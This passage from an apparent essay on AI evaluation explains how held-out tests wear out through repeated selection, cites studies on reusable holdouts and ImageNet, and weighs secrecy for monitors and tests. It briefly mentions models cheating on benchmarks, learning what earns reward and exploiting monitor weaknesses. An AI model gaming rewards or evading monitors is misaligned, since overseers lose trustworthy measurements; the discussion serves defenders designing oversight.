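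Wear also happens across training runs. A developer may change the data or the learning rate after seeing a held-out score, then run the whole process again. Suppose the held-out test has $m$ independent items, and the developer has received $k$ pass-or-fail results from it. Those results can lead to at most $2^k$ different final models. With 95 percent confidence, the measured success rate of the final model is then within

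$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln 40}{2m}}$$

of its true rate on such items. For 1,000 items, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for a model chosen without any feedback and 19 points after 100 pass-or-fail results. Restoring the original margin would take nearly 20,000 items. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it covers only chance differences between the test items and others like them. If the evaluator overrates flattery everywhere, more items will not help.

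Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *The reusable holdout*. They gave a standard procedure 10,000 examples with random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50 percent on new data. After the procedure used the held-out examples to choose its variables, its accuracy on those same examples was more than 60 percent. To prevent this, they limited what the analyst could learn from the held-out examples. If the training and held-out results were close, the analyst saw only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst saw the held-out result with noise added.

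A held-out test can wear out more slowly than this suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the best classifiers on the old test were generally still the best on the new one. The researchers concluded that repeated use of the old test was probably not the cause of the drop. However, people had adjusted those classifiers by hand, guided by a limited number of results. Reinforcement learning against a held-out score would wear it out far faster.

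Developers can therefore keep an evaluator useful for longer by using it less often and for simpler decisions. For example, they can use it for a yes-or-no decision about stopping a run instead of ranking 100 checkpoints. They can then use a second evaluator once, on the chosen model, to estimate its quality without the upward bias from selection. If they return to training because that result is bad, they have used the second evaluator for selection too.

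### What secrecy can protect

White says the things survival depends on include good intelligence, the ability to field new systems faster than the enemy, and tight security. Secrecy delays the enemy's response, and the delays described above suggest that it can do so for years when the enemy has no example of the weapon.

Secrecy gives a reward model in use almost no protection, because the model being trained can learn from the scores what earns reward. Secrecy is more useful for a monitor or a held-out test whose results stay out of training. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench. A monitor's prompt, if published, may end up in later models' training data.

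The case against secrecy starts with Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine, as long as the key is secret. Unlike a key, which is easy to replace, a seeker's wavelength band is hard to change, and so is a weakness that a monitor inherited from the model underneath it. A developer can replace hidden test questions as it would a key, but should assume that a capable attacker will work out the monitor's general design.

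Secrecy also keeps out people who could find faults. German leaders stopped research on chaff to protect the secret, which delayed their own defence against it. An AI company that hides how its monitor works makes it harder for outside researchers to find what the monitor misses. Hiding a known exploit also leaves others exposed to it.

A developer can publish a monitor's general method and measured error rates while keeping the current test items and thresholds private, with full access for independent testers who agree not to release them. Once the developer retires a set of test items, publishing it lets others check the old results. The only remaining drawback is that new items must differ enough from the old ones that the old ones don't give them away.
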